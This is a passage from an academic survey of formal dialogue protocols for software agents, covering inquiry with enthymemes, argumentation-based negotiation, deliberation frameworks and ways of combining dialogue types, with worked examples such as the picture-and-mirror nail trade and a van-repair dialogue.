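Black and Hunter (2008), in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, give another reason not to pool knowledge: pooling would not help anyone build agents that can talk to people. People leave out premises that they expect others to know. An argument with missing premises is called an enthymeme. For example, a man might tell his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain.

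In this system, each agent scores statements from 0 to 1 according to how far it can treat them as common knowledge with the other agent. When presenting an argument, it may leave out premises that score at least 0.5. The hearer tries to complete the argument from what it regards as common knowledge. If it succeeds, it replies *agree*. Otherwise it replies *quiz*, and the speaker adds a premise. This repeats until the hearer can complete the argument, which at worst requires the speaker to state it in full. The speaker then lowers the scores of the premises it had to add and raises the scores of those it successfully left out.

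Black and Hunter prove that if the pooled beliefs support an argument for the topic, the dialogue ends in agreement on an argument for it, which may be abbreviated. But agreement means only that the hearer has found some way to complete the argument. Suppose a husband tells his wife to take an umbrella because rain is likely and she is walking to work, but leaves out his rule that the two together call for an umbrella. She might fill the gap with a simpler rule, that rain alone calls for one. They agree, and he becomes more confident that his rule is common knowledge, although she never used it.

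*A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) provides moves for discovering when agents have misunderstood each other. In its example, Alice says she can eat at a restaurant today because she has found a job. Bob replies that she cannot afford it because she owes money, and she answers that she has made a deal with her creditors. When Bob asks what she means, she explains that she does not have to pay her bills today. He still cannot see why that is relevant, so he asks what she assumed he meant. She thought he was talking about the bills, but he meant that she has to pay Kate back today.

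Before this correction, Alice seems to have answered Bob's argument, although nothing she has said defeats it. Xydis and colleagues claim that in their system, under certain conditions, the status of each move matches that of the corresponding argument in Dung's graph. They also allow for dishonest speakers, so a participant could misreport what she originally meant.

### Experts who have to explain themselves

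Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed a game for groups of experts, who may be people or programs. They began with an analysis of what medical experts need when they consult each other. The game distinguishes three requests that other systems might treat as a single "why":

- *Explain* is for someone who knows that a statement is true but not why.
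- *Justify* is for someone who disagrees with it.
- *Clarify* is for someone who does not understand one of its terms.

Each request has a matching reply. The game produces a recommendation and a record of the explanations, which a system can later use to justify the recommendation to a patient or physician.

In an invented example, a psychologist, a general practitioner and an endocrinologist discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. The psychologist suggests depression. The endocrinologist suggests an underactive thyroid and, when asked to justify this, cites the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. They agree on some blood tests. The other two want to end the discussion, but the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to his proposal for one more test. The endocrinologist explains why that test is unnecessary for now, and all three agree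 to end the discussion.

Shaheen and colleagues class the game as an inquiry because the experts look for evidence for and against a recommendation. But parts of the example are closer to deliberation, since much of it is about which tests to order and the experts recommend actions as well as a diagnosis. Shaheen and colleagues built a prototype web application and report that a small user study, meant to guide further design, confirmed that the game meets medical experts' needs for collaboration. The study supports the choice of moves but does not establish that using the game improves experts' diagnoses.

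## Negotiation protocols in which agents give reasons

Agents in an inquiry are trying to answer the same question, so each gains by telling the other what it knows. In a negotiation, they compete for something scarce, such as use of the van at noon. The simplest negotiation protocols have three locutions, for making, accepting and rejecting an offer. With only these, agents can look for a deal that suits their initial preferences but cannot change each other's preferences.

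Reasons can. Suppose North offers South the van tomorrow morning in return for noon today, and South refuses. North could then try to change one of three things:

- South's beliefs, by telling it that the bridge closes at noon, so its round would fail anyway.
- South's goals, by pointing out that a courier could reach its one urgent customer, so it no longer needs the van today.
- South's valuation of the offer, by mentioning that the roads are emptier in the morning.

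Researchers call this approach argumentation-based negotiation. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997) write that it is persuasive because the exchanges can alter the agents' mental states.

### The picture and the mirror

The standard example comes from *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, by Parsons, Sierra and Jennings. Two home-improvement agents each want to hang something, but each has only some of the tools it needs.

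| | Picture agent | Mirror agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hang a picture | hang a mirror |
| Resources | picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | mirror, nail |
| Plans it knows | a hammer and nail will hang a picture; a screw and screwdriver will hang a mirror | a hammer and nail will hang a mirror |

The picture agent also knows that the mirror agent has a nail. The negotiation goes like this:

1. The picture agent asks for the nail. It argues that it intends to hang a picture, that the only way it knows requires a nail, and that the mirror agent has one to give.
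2. The mirror agent refuses. It argues that it intends to hang a mirror, that the only way it knows requires the nail, and that it would no longer have the nail if it gave it away.
3. The picture agent replies that a screw and screwdriver will also hang a mirror. It has both, doesn't need them, and will hand them over if asked. The mirror agent therefore doesn't need the nail.
4. The mirror agent accepts. It gives up the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

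After the second step, the agents are deadlocked because their arguments rebut each other and neither is stronger. The third step ends the deadlock by undercutting the mirror agent's argument. Under the agents' planning rules, an agent that knows only one method of reaching a goal must intend to get everything that method requires. Once the mirror agent learns of a second method, it can no longer infer that it must keep the nail.

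An exchange of offers alone would probably have failed. At the start, the mirror agent knows no use for a screw or a screwdriver, so it would have refused to trade its nail for them. It also has no hammer, so without a deal neither agent can hang anything. If the agents had money, the picture agent could perhaps have bought the nail, but the mirror agent would still have been unable to hang its mirror.

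In interest-based negotiation, agents discuss the goals behind their demands, since incompatible demands may serve compatible goals. For example, two agents may demand the same nail, one to hang a picture and the other to hang a mirror. An agent that knows the other's goal can suggest another way to reach it, or show that what the other demands would not achieve it. But if both agents wanted the same spot on the wall, explaining their goals would only reveal that those goals conflict too.

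### What the deal depends on

The home-improvement agents are unusually easy to deal with. They believe whatever they are told about another agent's beliefs, and they accept any proposal that they can't build an argument against. If the picture agent were wrong about the screw, or lying, the mirror agent would give away its nail and still be unable to hang its mirror. A rule of benevolence also makes the agents give away anything they don't intend to use if another agent asks for it, whereas a self-interested picture agent might have asked for something in return for the screwdriver.

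Parsons and colleagues embed the example in a general protocol. One agent makes a proposal, with or without an explanation. The other can accept it, criticise it, make a counter-proposal or withdraw, and either agent may then make further proposals. The dialogue ends when one agent accepts or withdraws, but no rule forces either to do so, which means the agents could exchange counter-proposals forever. Parsons and colleagues contrast their model with one by Tohmé, in which each proposal is more likely to be accepted than those before it. That condition lets Tohmé guarantee an agreement, but it assumes that the agents can always find a more acceptable proposal.

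Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis (2007) give a more abstract account in *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation*. They treat each agent as having a theory, and study how an agreement relates to both agents' theories, when an agreement is possible, and how the agents can reach it. They also define a concession and identify when an agent will make one. For example, an agent may give up a low-priority goal. In a workshop version of the framework, Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis (2008) say that a good argument makes an offer more likely to be accepted and can lead the other agent to reveal or abandon some of its goals. Whether an agreement is possible can therefore change during the dialogue, so a designer who checks only the agents' initial preferences may wrongly conclude that they cannot agree.

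### Locutions for offers and reasons

Protocols for persuasion need extra locutions before agents can use them to negotiate. McBurney and Parsons describe how Amgoud, Parsons and Maudet extended one such protocol with *request*, *promise* and *refuse*. A speaker can make a conditional promise to provide one resource in return for another. Sadri, Toni and Torroni then proposed a similar protocol with six locutions: *request*, *promise*, *accept*, *refuse*, *challenge* and *justify*. Requests and promises are about resources, while the other four are about earlier moves. If South refuses North's request for the van, North can challenge this, and South can justify the refusal by saying that it has a delivery at noon.

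McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues (2002), in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations*, specify a larger game for buying expensive goods such as cars. The game has eleven locutions, and its participants are buyers, sellers and advisors. Each purchase option is a list of attributes and their values, such as a red car with a top speed of 140 miles per hour and a price of $20,000.

| Locution | Speaker | What it does | Main condition or effect |
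|---|---|---|---|
| open_dialogue, enter_dialogue | anyone | starts or joins a dialogue about one type of product | the whole group hears it |
| seek_info | buyer or advisor | asks what is for sale, subject to a limit such as a maximum price | calls for a willing_to_sell in reply |
| willing_to_sell | seller or advisor | lists options that a seller would supply | not binding |
| desire_to_buy | buyer | requests options, including ones nobody has offered | not binding |
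| prefer | buyer | ranks one set of options above another | all the options must have come up already |
| refuse_to_buy, refuse_to_sell | buyer; seller | rejects options | illegal after the speaker has agreed to the same deal |
| agree_to_buy | buyer | commits the buyer to a purchase | the seller must have offered the option to this buyer |
| agree_to_sell | seller | commits the seller to the sale | the buyer must have agreed to buy first |
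| withdraw_dialogue | anyone | leaves | always legal for a participant |

Each participant has a public information store, which holds statements such as "this seller would supply this car", and a public commitment store, which holds only binding promises to act outside the dialogue. An entry in either store names the option, the agent concerned and the audience that heard the statement. Nobody can retract a commitment. The other statements need no *retract* move, because a seller who has uttered willing_to_sell can still back out by not agreeing to sell later.

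The binding moves come in a fixed order: the seller offers, the buyer agrees to buy, and the seller agrees to sell. After agree_to_buy, the buyer cannot back out, but the seller need not answer, and even a refusal leaves the commitment in the buyer's commitment store. An implementer should add a time limit and a rule that a refusal releases the buyer. Otherwise, a buyer that tries a second seller could end up committed to buying two cars.

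McBurney and colleagues aim for a public semantics, but the two locutions for opening and entering a dialogue have conditions that the other participants cannot check. The speaker must potentially need the product, or be willing to sell it or advise on it. Only these two locutions fail to meet the aim.

### A purchase, and what the proofs cover

In the paper's worked example, one buyer deals with two sellers:

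1. Seller 1 offers three options and Seller 2 offers two.
2. The buyer refuses all five.
3. Seller 2 offers two more.
4. The buyer announces that it prefers two of the original options, one from each seller, to the other three.
5. Seller 2 offers a copy of the preferred option from Seller 1, together with an entirely new option.
6. The buyer agrees to buy the new option, and Seller 2 agrees to sell it.

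The sellers learned from the buyer's refusal only that their offers were not good enough. Seller 2 learned from the buyer's ranking which of its rival's options to copy, but not why the buyer preferred them. It also had no move for asking why or for arguing that the buyer should want something else. McBurney and colleagues leave arguments about preferences to later work. Their protocol therefore allows more informative negotiation than offers alone, but it could not resolve the dispute over the nail, since neither agent could tell the other about a new plan. Adding *challenge* and *justify* would be a natural extension.

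The paper supplies decision procedures from marketing theory so that programs can generate these dialogues. A buyer first excludes options that fail a fixed requirement. For example, cheap tickets cannot make up for an airline's poor safety record. The buyer then compares the remaining options by trading off attributes such as price and comfort.

McBurney and colleagues prove that the locutions are sufficient for every stage of a purchase in which the agents talk, from opening the dialogue to confirming the deal. They also prove that agents with the decision procedures can generate dialogues automatically, because some procedure can produce each locution and every procedure eventually leads to one. This second proposition is weaker than it sounds, since the proof counts silence as a locution, and so an endless series of silences counts as an automated dialogue. The rules let a buyer alternate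 forever between considering the offers and searching in vain for new options, without saying anything. Neither proposition shows that the agents will reach a deal when one is available.

### Threats and rewards

North could also say, "If you don't give me the van, I will stop lending you my forklift." This makes refusing worse for South, but it doesn't show that North has the better claim to the van, and it gives South no information about the roads or the deliveries. Kraus and colleagues distinguished five types of argument for negotiation: threats, rewards, and appeals to precedent, to prevailing practice and to self-interest. The picture agent's remark about the screw is close to an appeal to self-interest, because it describes an advantage that doesn't depend on any punishment or favour.

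Amgoud and Prade point out in *Generation and evaluation of different types of arguments in negotiation* that AI systems had mostly used argumentation to handle inconsistent information, and so had used only one type of argument. They propose a logical framework that also covers threats and rewards.

South has to evaluate threats differently from other reasons. In a simple model, let *c* be the loss to South from giving up the van, *h* the harm of losing the forklift, and *p* the probability that North would carry out its threat. South should give in if *p* × *h* > *c*. It can answer the threat by disputing *p* ("you need our loading dock, so you won't risk a quarrel") or *h* ("we have hired our own forklift"). Neither answer bears on who should get the van. A threat can therefore produce an agreement that leaves South worse off than if the two had never spoken, which true information about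 a better plan would not normally do.

Rewards are harder to separate from ordinary offers. "Give me the van and I will load your parcels tomorrow" is a conditional promise, and the protocol with *promise* already covers it. South still has to judge whether North will keep the promise, unless it goes into a commitment store that someone enforces. A designer who allows threats has to decide whether to enforce them in the same way. Enforcement would make threats more credible and so give agents more reason to use them.

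### When reasons are worth giving

Parsons and colleagues did not test whether explanations help agents to agree, but Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) ran experiments on societies of agents that negotiate with arguments. They report four results:

- The more resources the agents had, the less they gained from arguing.
- Agents with imperfect knowledge performed better if they argued than if they did not.
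- Arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late.
- Letting agents negotiate about their social influences on one another improved performance, and did so efficiently.

The first two results fit the nail example. If nails had been plentiful, the picture agent could have asked someone else after the first refusal. If the mirror agent had already known about screws, it would have learned nothing from the argument. These results come from particular simulated societies, so they are better evidence for when arguing helps than for how much it would help in a real market.

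Finding reasons also takes computation. Parsons and colleagues calculate that if agents reason with simple if-then rules, the time needed to build an argument grows in proportion to the number of statements in their language. Finding a flaw in another agent's argument can take longer, because the agent may have to try to rebut every step. More expressive logics can make the computation impractical, and in full first-order logic a search for an argument that doesn't exist may never end. McBurney and colleagues restrict their game to major purchases partly for this kind of reason. Careful comparison is worth the effort when buying a car, but few people would want it for a small purchase such as toothpaste. Delay also matters when the buyer has a deadline, such as needing a fancy-dress costume before a party.

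A reason must also be acceptable to the agent that receives it. In *Argumentation-based Negotiation with Incomplete Opponent Profiles*, Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2019) have an agent pick its best option and then look for arguments that support that option in the *opponent's* theory. Because the agent knows only part of this theory, it looks for arguments that hold up despite the uncertainty. They report experimental evidence in favour of the method. An agent that knows almost nothing about its opponent may do better to ask a question first.

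Finally, an agent that gives reasons reveals information about itself. The picture agent's first argument reveals that it has no other way to hang its picture, and a less benevolent owner of the nail could demand more for it. McBurney and Parsons note that some participants enter a negotiation only to gather information or to send a signal to a third party. In the purchase example, Seller 1 stays after losing the sale to see how its rival responds. Parsons and colleagues therefore let an agent withhold its reasons when disclosing them would harm its interests. The risk of disclosure complicates the finding that arguing early is more efficient, because an agent that gives reasons with its first offer doesn't yet know whether the other side would have accepted the offer without them.

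## Deliberation protocols for agreeing on an action

When an urgent order arrives for the whole firm, North and South must decide together what the firm should do, and neither starts with a proposal. In *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) present what they describe as the first formal framework for such conversations. They had already set out its eight stages and most of its rules in a conference paper, *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001).

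### Why joint decisions need their own rules

A deliberation begins with an open question, such as where to go for dinner, whereas a persuasion dialogue can begin with a claim and a negotiation with an offer. Proposals may come only after the participants have discussed what matters to them. Hitchcock and colleagues also expect participants to share what they know and want. They class a conversation between agents who are unwilling to do so as a negotiation, so openness is part of their definition of deliberation rather than something their rules enforce.

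Many agent designers let an agent put forward only what it can already support with an acceptable argument of its own. In a deliberation, this restriction could keep the best option from coming up. Suppose North knows that a bicycle courier is free at noon, and South knows that the parcel is light enough for a bicycle. Neither has a complete argument for sending the courier, so neither would suggest it. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore let agents make proposals that they cannot yet defend. They add that even whimsical or random suggestions often help human groups.

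Participants must also be able to change proposals. The framework draws on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who held that an argument about an option usually considers it from only one or a few perspectives, and that a good response may be to modify the option. For example, someone might object to a law permitting euthanasia because malicious relatives could abuse it. The law's supporters could then amend it to require that the patient be of sound mind and consent beforehand. Prakken's persuasion framework would treat the objection as an attack that the supporters must defeat, but in this framework they can accept it and improve the proposal.

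### The eight stages

The protocol sorts statements into seven types: questions, goals, constraints, perspectives, facts, actions and evaluations. A perspective is a criterion for judging actions, such as cost. An evaluation judges one action against a goal, constraint or perspective, as in "a taxi is expensive".

| Stage | What happens | Main locutions |
|---|---|---|
| Open | someone raises the governing question and at least one other agent joins | open_dialogue, enter_dialogue |
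| Inform | the agents discuss the question, goals, constraints, perspectives and facts | propose, assert, retract, ask_justify |
| Propose | they suggest actions | propose |
| Consider | they evaluate and compare the actions | assert, prefer, ask_justify |
| Revise | they change the actions, or the question, goals, constraints or perspectives | propose |
| Recommend | one agent puts an action forward for acceptance | move, assert |
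| Confirm | every agent accepts it again | assert |
| Close | agents leave | withdraw_dialogue |

The stages need not come in this order, and the agents can return to most of them as often as they like. The limits are:

- Open comes first and happens only once.
- An Inform stage must come before any other stage except Open and Close.
- A Propose stage must come before the first Consider, Revise, Recommend or Confirm stage.
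- The agents can enter Confirm only after a Recommend stage in which they all accepted the action. Once they have all confirmed it, they must close the dialogue.

### What the locutions commit a speaker to

In the 2001 version, the locutions change the speaker's commitment store as follows:

| Locution | Condition | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| propose | none | none |
| assert | none | adds the statement |
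| prefer *a* to *b* | agents have asserted evaluations of both *a* and *b* | adds the preference |
| ask_justify | the hearer has asserted the statement | none |
| move *a* | an agent has proposed or asserted *a* | adds *a* as the action to choose |
| retract | the speaker has made the assertion, preference or recommendation and not yet retracted it | removes it |

Agents can make suggestions freely with *propose*, because a proposal creates no commitment and nobody can demand a justification for it. An agent that uses *assert* must, if asked to justify its claim, either retract it or open a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation to defend it.

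Hitchcock and colleagues illustrate the rules with three participants who discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones:

1. P2 proposes judging the options by degree of risk, and P3 proposes economic cost.
2. P1 proposes banning the sale of phones, and P3 proposes doing nothing.
3. P1 asserts that a ban carries the lowest risk. P3 asserts that it is expensive.
4. P1 responds by proposing limits on phone use instead.
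5. P2 introduces feasibility as a third perspective and asserts that limits are impractical.
6. P1 states a preference for a ban over limits.

At step 5, the dialogue goes back to the Inform stage because the new proposal made P2 think of a new criterion. P1's last move is legal because the participants have evaluated both options. Nobody has evaluated doing nothing, so P3 cannot yet state a preference for it.

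The rule is meant to keep preferences open to challenge, but it does little to ensure this. The participants have judged a ban by its risk and cost, but limits only by their feasibility, so P1 has compared the two options without applying any one criterion to both. The others can ask P1 to justify the evaluation of a ban but not the preference itself, because *ask_justify* does not apply to preferences. Hitchcock and colleagues left arguments about the importance of different perspectives to later work, although people who agree on the facts often disagree about this.

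### Reaching a decision and stopping

For the group to decide on an action, one agent must recommend it with *move*, and every other agent must then assert it. In the Confirm stage, all the agents assert the action, including the one that recommended it. This repetition records the group's decision and strengthens the participants' commitment to it.

Any agent can block a decision by staying silent. The others cannot tell whether a silent agent objects, is abstaining or has crashed. The 2007 version adds a *reject* locution, which at least lets an agent object explicitly. The dialogue continues as long as two agents remain, and it can end normally without a decision.

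In *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman question whether existing models can represent natural deliberation, particularly when to close the discussion and what to do when circumstances change. The eight stages only partly deal with the second problem. If the bridge closes while North and South are still talking, they can return to Inform and revise their plan, but if it closes just after they have confirmed the plan, they have to start a new dialogue. On the first problem, Hitchcock and colleagues ask how participants can know that they have found every option worth considering, but they have no rule for it, so an implementer would need a deadline, at least for urgent orders.

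The rules also don't specify which legal move an agent should make. Hitchcock and colleagues list the mechanisms an agent would need, such as ones for finding and revising options. They argue that agents with all these mechanisms could deliberate automatically. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is building the mechanisms.

### Arguments that appeal to goals and values

An evaluation such as "a taxi is expensive" gives a reason against an action but does not explain why expense should matter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a fuller pattern of argument, called an argument scheme, with five parts:

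- the current circumstances: a hospital needs a spare part today, and it is in North's warehouse
- the action: the firm should send a courier
- the new circumstances that result: the part will be at the hospital by one o'clock
- the goal that these achieve: the firm will have filled the order today
- the value that achieving the goal in this way promotes: thrift, because couriers are cheap

The scheme separates goals from values because agents with the same goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. North and South both want the part to arrive today, but North may care more about speed and South about cost.

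An opponent can attack such an argument using a set of critical questions. These include whether another action would achieve the same goal or promote the same value, whether the action has a side effect that harms a value, and whether the circumstances are as described. In *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney turned their theory of persuasion about action into the PARMA protocol and implemented it for two human users. The protocol lets participants propose, attack and defend an action or the choice to do nothing.

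### Black and Atkinson's protocol

*Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) presents a protocol for two software agents that share a goal but rank values differently. It assumes that the agents do not mislead each other and have already settled any dispute about the facts.

Each agent has a model of the states the world could be in, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the effect of each change on each value. For a change from *q* to *q*′, δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) is + if the change promotes the value *v*, − if it demotes *v*, and = if it does neither. An argument is a tuple ⟨*a*, *p*, *v*, *s*⟩, where action *a* achieves goal *p* and has effect *s* on value *v*. The argument is for the action if *s* is + and against it if *s* is −.

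Arguments about the same goal attack each other in three cases:

- An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action, but not the other way round.
- Arguments for different actions attack each other.
- Arguments for the same action attack each other if they appeal to different values.

Each agent uses its own ranking of values to decide which attacks succeed. An argument against an action defeats an argument for it unless the agent ranks the second argument's value higher. When two arguments attack each other, one defeats the other only if its value ranks higher for the agent. The agent then computes Dung's preferred extensions and finds an action *agreeable* if at least one of them contains an argument for it.

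With these definitions, an agent can find the agreeable actions in two steps. It first discards every argument for an action if an argument against the same action appeals to an equally or more important value. From the remaining arguments in favour, it then keeps those that appeal to the most important value among them. The actions they support are agreeable. Black and Atkinson call this value the agent's winning value, which the agent need not rank first.

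The agents take turns and have four moves: *open*, *assert*, *agree* and *close*. They may not repeat an argument. An agent can agree to an action that the other has proposed, but must give a new argument before agreeing to the same action again. Two consecutive *agree* moves for the same action end the dialogue successfully, and two consecutive *close* moves end it without a decision.

As in Black and Hunter's inquiry system, a strategy selects the next move. Each agent does the first of these that it can:

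1. Agree to an action that it finds agreeable.
2. Assert an argument for an agreeable action.
3. Assert an argument against an action that somebody has proposed and that it does not find agreeable.
4. Close.

An agent with several arguments to choose from picks one whose value it thinks is most likely to be the other agent's winning value. It estimates this likelihood for each value as a number from 0 to 1.

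### Three ways to deliver a spare part

Suppose the firm could send the hospital's spare part by van, taxi or courier, and all three would get it there today. North ranks speed first, then thrift, then care of the goods. South ranks care first, then thrift, then speed. At the start they have these arguments:

| Agent | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| North | for the taxi: it can leave at once | speed |
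| North | for the courier: a bicycle avoids the traffic | speed |
| North | for the courier: couriers charge little | thrift |
| North | against the van: it is out until two o'clock | speed |
| South | for the van: the firm already pays for it | thrift |
| South | against the taxi: the fare is high | thrift |

North knows nothing about South's priorities, so it starts all three estimates at 0.5.

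| Move | Agent | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | opens a dialogue about delivering the part today | |
| 2 | North | argues for the taxi because it is fast | the taxi and the courier are agreeable to North, and it chooses among its three arguments for them arbitrarily |
| 3 | South | argues for the van because it is cheap | South ranks thrift above speed, so the high fare rules out the taxi |
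| 4 | North | argues for the courier because it is cheap | South did not agree at move 3, so North has lowered its estimate for speed to 0.4 |
| 5 | South | agrees to the courier | the van and the courier are both agreeable to South, and agreeing comes first in its strategy |
| 6 | North | agrees to the courier | the courier is fast |

Both agents accept the courier, but for different reasons, and neither has changed its ranking. At move 4, North also argues from thrift, although it favours the courier for its speed.

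North lowered its estimate by only 0.1 because South's refusal had other possible explanations. Black and Atkinson's rule lowers the estimate by 0.2 if the proposer has no objections left, and by 0.4 if it has objections left but no further arguments from the same value. If it has neither, the estimate falls to 0, because that value cannot be the other agent's winning value. Black and Atkinson say experiments could improve these figures. They leave for later the cases where an estimate should rise, such as when South argues from thrift at move 3.

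### What an agreement guarantees

Black and Atkinson report that dialogues that follow their strategy always end. If a dialogue ends in agreement, both agents find the chosen action agreeable at that point. If any action is agreeable to both agents when the dialogue ends, they will have agreed on one.

These guarantees cover only what each agent knows by then. Suppose North also knows that couriers sometimes break fragile parts. This gives North an argument against the courier based on care, but North ranks care last, so the courier stays agreeable to it. Under the strategy, an agent objects only to actions it rejects, so North never mentions the risk. The dialogue goes as before, and South agrees to the courier, which it would have refused if it had known about the risk. If both agents knew all the arguments, South would accept only the van and North only the taxi or the courier, so they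 would have no option in common.

Black and Atkinson give an abstract example with a worse result. Each agent knows of an objection to the agreed action that would matter only to the other agent, but neither mentions it. If both had raised their objections, a different action would have been agreeable to both. They conclude that their strategy is unsuitable when the agents must find the best action given everything they know, but may be suitable when any agreement is enough.

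The agents can also fail to agree when their pooled arguments would make some action agreeable to both. If neither finds any action agreeable at the start, neither proposes anything, although each may have the argument that would convince the other. Hitchcock and colleagues saw this danger in letting agents suggest only what they can already justify. A better model of the other agent helps in some cases. Black and Atkinson prove that the dialogue ends in agreement if, at some point, one agent both correctly identifies the value that would win for the other given all their arguments and accepts an argument for an action that the pooled arguments make agreeable to both.

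The protocol cannot compare several agreeable actions. At move 5, the van would have suited South equally well, but South agreed to the courier because it could accept only North's proposals. Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2011) object that existing models do not connect the arguments with the choice of a winning proposal. Their framework records which move each reply answers, as Prakken's does for persuasion, to keep the dialogue coherent and to help select an outcome. A designer could use this record to set aside proposals with unanswered objections before the agents compare the rest.

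### Would a vote be simpler?

Voting would take fewer messages than deliberating, but North and South would have tied if they had voted before talking, with North backing the taxi or the courier and South backing the van. South had no argument for the courier until North supplied one. A vote also needs a list of options, and producing that list is part of the purpose of deliberation. Hitchcock and colleagues planned to allow majority voting instead of unanimity in the Confirm stage. This would stop a single agent from blocking a decision, but the agents would still need the earlier stages.

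Merging the agents' plans has a similar limitation, because the agents must already have plans. In the TRAINS project, for example, a computer assistant and a human rail-freight scheduler each began with a plan, and the human's goal took priority. Hitchcock and colleagues consider this closer to two-way persuasion than to deliberation.

Merging all the agents' *arguments* is a more serious alternative. It would have exposed the risk of breakage, which stayed hidden under Black and Atkinson's strategy. For two cooperative agents with six or seven short arguments between them, exchanging everything at the start would probably be simpler and safer. As in an inquiry, a selective dialogue makes more sense when privacy matters or there is too much to send.

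Some experimental evidence suggests that arguing works better than simpler methods. Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated Black and Atkinson's type of system and found that it typically outperformed a basic algorithm for forming a consensus. The results depended on the settings, and the simulated agents never had any arguments in common at the start, which probably favours dialogue because everything one agent said was new to the other. Agents that run the same software on the same data would have less to learn from each other, so a vote might work nearly as well for them.

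## Combining several types of dialogue in one conversation

A deliberation can stall on a question of fact. Suppose the delivery van's battery keeps going flat, and North and South have to choose a repair. North proposes a new battery because the old one is five years old. South suspects the alternator, which charges the battery, and proposes replacing that instead. They cannot sensibly choose until they know which part is at fault, so they settle the cause first and then return to the decision. They need a persuasion dialogue if each wants to defend its own diagnosis, but an inquiry suits them better if both care more about finding the fault than about their first guesses.

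Before leaving the deliberation, the two agents should record where it stopped, including the proposals so far and whose turn it is. They should also record the type and topic of the inner dialogue they are about to start. When they return, they should record how the inner dialogue ended (with an answer, without one, or because one of them left) and which of its results count in the deliberation. Otherwise South might treat the faulty alternator as settled while North still regards it as a suggestion.

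### Reed's dialogue frames

When McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues*, took up this problem, they knew of only one earlier proposal for representing mixed conversations, Chris Reed's *Dialogue Frames in Agent Communication* (1998). According to the extracts from Reed's paper in *Modelling Dialogue Types* (2007), each agent has a set of beliefs B, a set of contracts C and a set of plans P, and each type of dialogue concerns one of these:

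{(persuade, B), (negotiate, C), (inquire, B), (deliberate, P), (infoseek, B)}

A dialogue frame has four elements: the type of dialogue, the kind of thing it is about, the particular topic, and the sequence of utterances. North and South's conversation has an outer frame, a deliberation about a plan (which repair to make), and an inner frame, an inquiry about a belief (what caused the fault). The inquiry can give them a reason for a plan, but they still have to choose the plan.

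A frame opens when one agent proposes it and another accepts. It closes when an agent makes a characteristic utterance accepting or conceding the topic. During a frame, an agent can ask to switch to another type of dialogue. If the others agree, the new dialogue runs until they complete it or switch again.

McBurney and Parsons admire the flexibility of this scheme but call it "descriptive and not generative". They compare a frame to a tape recording, because it contains what the agents said but not the rules for what they may say next. The closing rule is also a problem for inquiries. If North and South never find the cause, neither has anything to accept or concede, so it is unclear how they would close the frame.

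### Topics, dialogues and control

McBurney and Parsons's framework has three layers. The topic layer is the language for the topics the agents discuss. The dialogue layer contains a game for each type of dialogue, and each game has its own locutions, commitments, and rules for combining locutions and ending the dialogue. In the control layer, the agents discuss which dialogues to start and end.

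Agents can combine dialogues in several ways. Let *D*(*r*) be a deliberation about the repair and *I*(*c*) an inquiry into the cause.

- **Sequence**, *G*; *H*: the agents complete *G* and then start *H*. In *I*(*c*); *D*(*r*), they find the cause before they discuss repairs at all.
- **Iteration**, *G*ⁿ: they complete *G* n times in a row. North might ask South for the engine temperature three times.
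- **Parallel running**, *G* ∩ *H*: they conduct both at once until they have completed both. North and South could look for the cause while they negotiate over who pays for a hired van. McBurney and Parsons mention air-crash investigations, which investigators often divide into simultaneous smaller inquiries.
- **Embedding**, *G*[*H* | Φ]: they conduct *G* until they have made the sequence of moves Φ, switch to *H*, and resume *G* where they left it once *H* is complete. *G* stays open throughout.

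The framework also has a test, ⟨*p*⟩, which checks whether *p* is true. If *p* is false, the innermost open dialogue ends immediately. For example, the agents could test whether the garage is still open today and stop discussing repairs if it is not. Both agents would need to trust the source of the answer.

The repair conversation is *D*(*r*)[*I*(*c*) | Φ], where Φ contains the two proposals and the request to interrupt. The sequence *I*(*c*); *D*(*r*) would cover the same two topics, but the agents would have to know beforehand that the cause was in doubt. With embedding, they can start the inquiry when the disagreement comes up.

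### Dialogues about dialogues

To start a dialogue *G* about *p*, an agent opens a short control dialogue, BEGIN(*G*(*p*)), by asking the others for their consent. *G* starts only if they all agree. Every game also contains the locution PROPOSE_RETURN_CONTROL, with which any participant can ask at any time to go back to the control layer. Here is how North and South could use these moves:

| Move | Agent | What the agent does | Dialogues open afterwards, besides control |
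|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | BEGIN(*D*(*r*)) | none |
| 2 | South | agrees | deliberation |
| 3 | North | proposes a new battery | deliberation |
| 4 | South | proposes a new alternator | deliberation |
| 5 | North | PROPOSE_RETURN_CONTROL | deliberation |
| 6 | South | agrees | deliberation |
| 7 | North | BEGIN(*I*(*c*)) | deliberation |
| 8 | South | agrees | deliberation, inquiry |
| 9 | North | reports that the battery gets only 12 volts while the engine runs | deliberation, inquiry |
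| 10 | South | explains that a working alternator would supply more, so the alternator is at fault | deliberation, inquiry |
| 11 | North | accepts this, which completes the inquiry | deliberation |
| 12 | North | accepts South's proposal of a new alternator | none |

The control dialogue then ends too, because no other dialogue is open. The agents can also end a dialogue before it reaches its objective by agreeing to do so in another control dialogue, END(*G*(*p*)).

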